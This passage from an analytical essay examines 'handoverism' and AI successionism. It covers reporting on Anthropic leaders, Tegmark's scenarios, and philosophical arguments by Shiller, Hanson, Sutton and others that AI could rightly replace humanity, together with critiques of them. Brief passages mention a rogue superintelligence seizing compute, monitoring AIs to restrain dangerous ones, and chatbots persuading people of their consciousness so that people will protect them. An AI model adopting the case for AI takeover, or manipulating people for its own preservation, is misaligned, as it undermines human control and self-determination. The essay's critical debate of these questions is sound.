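On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees believed that people would, and in many cases should, hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. The reasoning starts from self-driving cars: once statistics show that these are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical.

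Mills linked this view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei told the New York Times that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he imagined a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. But Mills reported that Amodei expected many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

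Amodei replied on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he believed people should "surrender human free will" to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to the old argument for autocracy, that a single ruler can decide faster.

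He also distinguished government by AI, which he opposes, from letting AI carry out a whole task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view of the second depends on the task, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He thinks such automation is often desirable and will save many lives, but that slowing or stopping it may make sense where it threatens jobs or lets AI build more powerful AI without enough supervision.

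This is a reasonable place to stop the argument from self-driving cars, because voters who come to dislike the cars can ban them, but they can't vote out an AI that permanently controls the government. If Amodei means what he wrote, he has ruled out both Alexander's "God" and anything like "Descendants", since in both people eventually lose the power to reverse the decision.

Williams doubts that Amodei means his denial. He argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. According to Parekh, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown talked about a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. But Parekh lists Brown as expecting a handoff, not as wanting one, and a colleague's opinion is poor evidence of Amodei's. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that the denial matched Amodei's other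 public statements. He called Mills's framing uncharitable, since people already let AI make decisions whenever they use it to write software. Mowshowitz has the better case on the public record, though neither writer can settle what Amodei thinks privately.

Anthropic's competitors have been keen to argue the opposite. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be "okay" with one. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeat slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else.

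Mowshowitz argues that most of the companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan for superintelligence once they have built it. If he is right, executives can bring about a handover even while sincerely rejecting it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has suggested using monitoring and well-behaved AIs to keep the dangerous ones in check. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers no worse than handover is not building superintelligent AI at all.

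### People who want to be the successors

Torres has a different complaint about the vocabulary. Samuel's article and a 2026 Substack article by the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström both discuss "AI successionism", and Torres thinks the term gives readers the false impression that AI is the only successor people in Silicon Valley envision. Many people there reject AI successionism but hope that enhanced or uploaded humans will succeed humanity instead. Torres calls their outlook TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism.

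The two camps disagree about whether humanity's successors must descend from humans. AI successionists would accept machines built from scratch, which Torres compares to an invasive species let loose on an island. The other camp wants the successors to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres's examples of this second camp include Altman, who signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain so that it can one day be digitised. Another is Amodei, who has written that uploading might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he also says it carries risks.

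Some of these people say they want ordinary humans to survive alongside posthumans. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it implausible, because posthumans would find us useless and want the resources we consume. Where each position falls among Tegmark's scenarios depends on who ends up in charge and whether biological humans are still around.

| | Biological humans survive | Biological humans die out |
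|---|---|---|
| **AI is in charge** | Handoverism; "Benevolent dictator", "Zookeeper" | AI successionism, if it comes to extinction; "Conquerors", "Descendants" |
| **Enhanced or uploaded humans are in charge, or share power** | The coexistence view; "Libertarian utopia" | The replacement that Torres warns about; none of the twelve scenarios is devoted to it |

The bottom right-hand corner is a gap in Tegmark's list, and Torres is right that people who debate only AI will miss it. But Torres goes too far in treating nearly everyone in the bottom row as in favour of extinction. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Someone who hopes to live alongside uploads may be wrong about how that would end without wanting humans to disappear. The prediction that humans would die out is also doubtful, since posthumans, like the AI in "Zookeeper",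 would give up very little by letting people live.

### Where Tegmark stands now

In 2017 Tegmark mostly asked readers which future they wanted, but he has since become much more definite about what he doesn't want. In March 2023 his institute published an open letter, which Musk signed, calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions.

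In October 2025 the institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed "safely and controllably". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

"Descendants" might conceivably meet the second condition, since the people in it are delighted with their robot children. It could hardly meet the first, because the machines outlive everyone who might have controlled them.

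## Could replacement by AI be acceptable?

People who would accept replacement by AI have different reasons. Some think AIs could have better lives than humans, some regard AIs as our children, and others think nobody can prevent replacement. A more cautious group wants artificial successors only as a fallback in case some other catastrophe wipes us out. Whatever the reason, somebody would have to agree to replacement on behalf of everyone else, and it is hard to see who could.

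### Would AIs have better lives than us?

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a careful version of the argument that AIs should replace us because they would be better off. Put simply, it goes like this:

1. We should greatly improve the lives of future generations if it costs us comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are.
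2. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours and use fewer resources.
3. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so making room for them would cost us comparatively little.
4. Therefore, once we can create such beings, we should let humanity die out and devote the resources to them.

Shiller defends the first premise with the example of global warming. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for future generations, even if the people harmed would never have been born under a different policy. He argues that if it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, we also have a reason to make it much better by making a small sacrifice.

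The second premise assumes that artificial minds can match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. It also assumes that their designers can fairly easily leave out human defects such as cruelty and ageing, which we have because evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy. Shiller answers the objection that a life without obstacles would be shallow by saying that designers could give AIs exactly as much imperfection as is good for them. He also responds to people who would rather improve humans, arguing that starting from scratch is probably easier and that even perfected humans would still need a lot of food and space.

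Shiller rules out force and suicide, would not stop anyone from having children, and calls replacement the "good and decent thing" without claiming that it is a duty. In a footnote, he suggests it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth too, because wild animals suffer so much. Readers who find that absurd may doubt his premises, and he accepts that sceptics can read his paper as a reason to reject one of them.

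Daniel Faggella, who coined the term "worthy successor", thinks value includes more than well-being. His interview series, which includes *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, is about posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". He imagines a being "above man as man is above rodents" (quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025), and thinks there may be goods as far beyond us as novels are beyond rats. He says such a being would have more "potentia", but it is hard to know what would count as more of it. Similar proposals go wrong when they are defined exactly. For instance, if value is complexity, and complexity is the length of the description something needs, then random noise is the most valuable thing.

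Sigal Samuel, whose article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism, objects that value is always value to someone, so a universe cannot simply contain more of it the way a tank can contain more water. This is a good objection to potentia if potentia doesn't have to benefit anyone, but it is weak against Shiller's argument, because a conscious AI would be someone to whom things could have value.

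The AI researcher Nina Panickssery has a better answer to Shiller. She grants that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she doesn't think she needs a theory of value to refuse.

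Shiller compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own sex or race, as Larry Page did when he called Elon Musk a speciesist. People have used loyalty to their own kind to excuse terrible things, but preferring your own family is not always a prejudice. Parents may spend their money on their own child when a stranger's child needs it more, though they may not rob the stranger. Racism wrongs people who exist and have a claim to equal treatment, whereas an AI that nobody has built has no claim to be built. Shiller could reply that the future victims of climate change don't exist yet either. But somebody will have to live in the climate we leave behind, whereas if we never build the AIs, they will never exist to be wronged. If conscious AIs did exist and Panickssery's preference led people to mistreat them, that preference would be much harder to defend.

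The third premise is also doubtful. Shiller points out that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny. But people who hope for grandchildren, or who want others to carry on their work, would lose something important even if they were comfortable.

Even if all three premises are true, they support giving AIs most of the resources but hardly support human extinction. Suppose an AI's life is twice as good as a human's and uses a tenth of the resources. If humans would produce 1 unit of well-being with all the resources, AIs would produce 20. If humans kept 1% of the resources, the total would be 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 1 = 19.81, which is less than 1% lower. The sacrifice would be even smaller for AIs that had built a Dyson sphere, because letting humans keep all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take only about one two-billionth of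 the Sun's light. Shiller himself says that a token number of humans could remain for the sake of diversity.

### Are AIs our descendants?

Robin Hanson's argument does not require AIs to be better than us. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, which he wrote in August 2023, he takes up Moravec's phrase and insists that AIs will be "literally our descendants":

1. Our descendants are those who inherit whatever parts of us shape behaviour.
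2. In humans, those parts are now mostly cultural.
3. AIs will inherit our culture and pass it on to the AIs they build.
4. Therefore AIs are our descendants, and it is a mistake to fight them because they are strange.

Hanson calls the inherited parts "genes", whether they are in DNA or in culture. He thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. The ones he expects AIs to receive include laughter, love, art, law and democracy. Natural selection, he says, favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones. He compares people who fear AI to someone who wants to stop anybody from leaving Earth, because space is bigger and the people who settled there would eventually dominate. Before anyone has left, there are no space people to be rivals, only possible descendants who might live in space. (Hanson also thought that AIs were at least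 decades away from being able to do most human jobs. That looks much too slow now, but his argument about descent does not depend on it.)

Panickssery distinguishes two ways in which chimps might be replaced by a more intelligent species. They might evolve into humans, with each generation coming from the one before and approving of it. Or they might raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become highly intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She could accept a very gradual change of the first kind. In the second case, the chimps have lost their future to another species, and the llamas' goodness doesn't help the chimps.

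Hanson could fairly answer that the llamas inherit nothing from the chimps, while AIs learn from human writing. If the chimps had taught the llamas everything they knew, the llamas would look more like heirs. But this wouldn't explain why the chimps should stop having babies. A couple who adopt a brilliant child do not normally give up their other children. Descent may be a reason to leave AIs part of the future, but not all of it.

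In his space analogy, Hanson allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. This exception weakens the analogy, because with AI it would apply to nearly everyone who has or wants biological children. He can avoid this problem by counting cultural descendants equally, but many parents would disagree. They love their children whether or not the children share their taste in music, and what natural selection favours doesn't determine what they should care about.

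Kinship is also weak evidence that the heirs will be good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this point in an interview with Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Nazis were human too, Patel said, and if we thought the next generation would be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them. He suggested giving AIs robust values, as parents try to do for their children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop people from teaching children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

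### Is it going to happen anyway?

Sutton thinks it is a choice whether we regard AIs as our offspring or are horrified by them. He does not think we have a choice about succession itself, for which he gave Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
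3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.
5. Therefore AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will succeed us.

Sutton then asks people to look at this from "the point of view of the universe". In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they themselves work. Now humans are designing intelligent machines, which will understand themselves well enough to design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this new stage. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urged people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

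The obvious objection is that even if AI will replace humanity, it does not follow that it should. Everyone will die, but doctors still try to postpone death, and nobody concludes that murder is acceptable. Sutton's four-step argument leads only to a prediction, and he accepts that succession could go well or badly. Patel gave him the example of a Russian in the early 1900s who thought the tsar was ruining the country. That Russian might well want change, but should ask what kind of change before supporting the Bolsheviks.

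Sutton's defenders can reply that nobody has a duty to prevent the unpreventable, so we would do better to make succession go well. That would be sensible if all four steps were secure, but the first does not rule out a ban. Countries can agree on one ban without agreeing on how to run the world. Every member of the United Nations, for example, ratified the treaty against the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence might still fail, because superintelligence would be much more tempting than those chemicals, which had good substitutes, but disagreement alone does not make failure inevitable. The steps also don't establish when succession would happen, and a century's delay would matter a great deal to people alive today.

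Sutton told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way you want. That criticism applies at least as much to people who build superintelligence, because they would be deciding the future of many others who don't want it. He also said that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, but people can't meaningfully refuse succession if it is inevitable. His concern for consent also doesn't fit easily with what he told the Wall Street Journal for its essay on "Cheerful Apocalyptics". According to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the writer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, and Sutton began his answer by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

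### AI successors as insurance

The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça do not want AI to replace a healthy humanity. In a 2024 article, "Human Extinction and AI", they propose artificial successors as a fallback:

1. A catastrophe such as runaway climate change or a pandemic might wipe out humanity despite our best efforts.
2. Artificial successors could survive it and preserve some of what we value.
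3. This would be better than leaving nothing behind.
4. Therefore we should prepare such successors in case we need them.

Alexandre Erler replies in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) that the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. He adds that the successors might not survive if AI caused the extinction, because a rogue superintelligence would probably try to acquire all the computing power it could, including whatever the successors ran on. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be ready in time to fight back. Erler answers that friendly AIs capable of stopping a rogue one could presumably save the humans as well.

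They also suggest that the rogue AI might itself be a tolerable successor to humanity. Erler doubts this because the AI in the usual scenarios is an unconscious tool that carries out an instruction in a perverse way. For example, it might give everyone cancer in order to find a cure as quickly as possible.

Erler replies on behalf of Lavazza and Vilaça that nobody can be certain of avoiding every catastrophe, so it would be irresponsible to plan only for success. This is a good reply, but the value of AI successors as insurance against extinction depends on what they would be like. Lavazza and Vilaça consider successors that carry on a person's memories, beliefs and desires but aren't conscious. On some theories of personal identity, the person would then survive human extinction as a machine that feels nothing. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even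 if we became brilliant at chess or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He concludes that their case would be much stronger for conscious AIs.

Preparing the successors could also help cause the disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 5% chance of extinction, that the successors have a 50% chance of working, and that their future would be worth 20% as much as ours. The insurance is then worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5% of the value of a human future. If building such powerful successors raised the risk of extinction by even one percentage point, we would be better off without them. The case looks better for successors that people could store safely and that would start up only after everyone was dead, but it would be difficult to design a switch that never went off early.

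### Who could agree to it?

Shiller and Sutton both say they want replacement to be voluntary. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that it could be, and the core of his argument is simple:

1. Replacing humanity would be legitimate only if people agreed to it.
2. Most people want their children to inherit the future.
3. Therefore anyone who wanted to replace humanity now would need force or trickery.

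He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. He thinks humanity should become much wiser, individually and collectively, before ever considering a handover.

A successionist could object that nobody needs humanity's permission to have a robot child instead of a human one. Couples already decide whether to have children, and if enough of them chose robots, humanity would die out without violating anyone's rights. But groups like the Amish would probably refuse, so complete extinction would still require overruling them.

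Kulveit's appeal to future people is weaker, because future people have no more claim to be born than unbuilt AIs have to be built. The case against replacement is safer if it rests on people who exist and the children they want.

Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017) asked visitors to his institute's website whether there should be superintelligence, who should control it and which of the book's twelve scenarios they preferred. The published results cover the first 14,866 respondents. They chose to take part, and people who seek out a survey about superintelligence are unlikely to be typical, so even a large majority for "Descendants" would not have shown that the public accepted it.

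The institute's poll of US adults in October 2025 is more relevant to public opinion. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, and they preferred oversight like that of medicines to letting companies regulate themselves. The institute campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for some caution about the poll. People can also want strict safety rules without having a view on AI successors. Still, people who want AI tested like a new drug seem very unlikely to accept their leaders letting it replace them.

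Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is also seem to agree that human extinction would be bad. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun thinks the risks are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable. The guests on one podcast are not a random sample of experts. Someone who thinks extinction would be acceptable disagrees with both men about values, and better forecasts would not settle that disagreement.

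### Do people believe it because it is comforting?

In October 2025, Kulveit proposed an explanation for why the idea of AI replacing humanity spreads even though so few people want it to happen. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they work to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. Even people who don't expect a disaster may be sad that machines will outdo them at everything they are proud of. Successionism relieves this distress by presenting the builders as heroes and the end of humanity as progress. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve such distress to spread whether or not they are true.

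He thinks successionists built their view from older ideas, including that AIs are our children and that history is moving towards them anyway. He notes that believers in ideologies that led to genocide also claimed to know where history was going. AIs may now spread such ideas themselves, since a chatbot that persuades people it is conscious can get them to protect it.

This is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment showing that distress makes people successionists. He also acknowledges that most people in AI find other ways to feel better, such as believing that the risk is low or that the good guys should build advanced AI first.

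One reader objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. The reader added that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, since it is also flattering to believe that you are among the few people trying to save the world. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of AI doom and had made notes on it. He had also said from the start that he was explaining why successionism spreads, not judging whether it is true, and had put brief counterarguments in an appendix.

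If Kulveit's explanation is correct, AI developers would find successionism attractive whether or not it were true, so its popularity among them is not evidence for it. But the explanation does not refute Shiller's argument, whose premises could be comforting and still be true.
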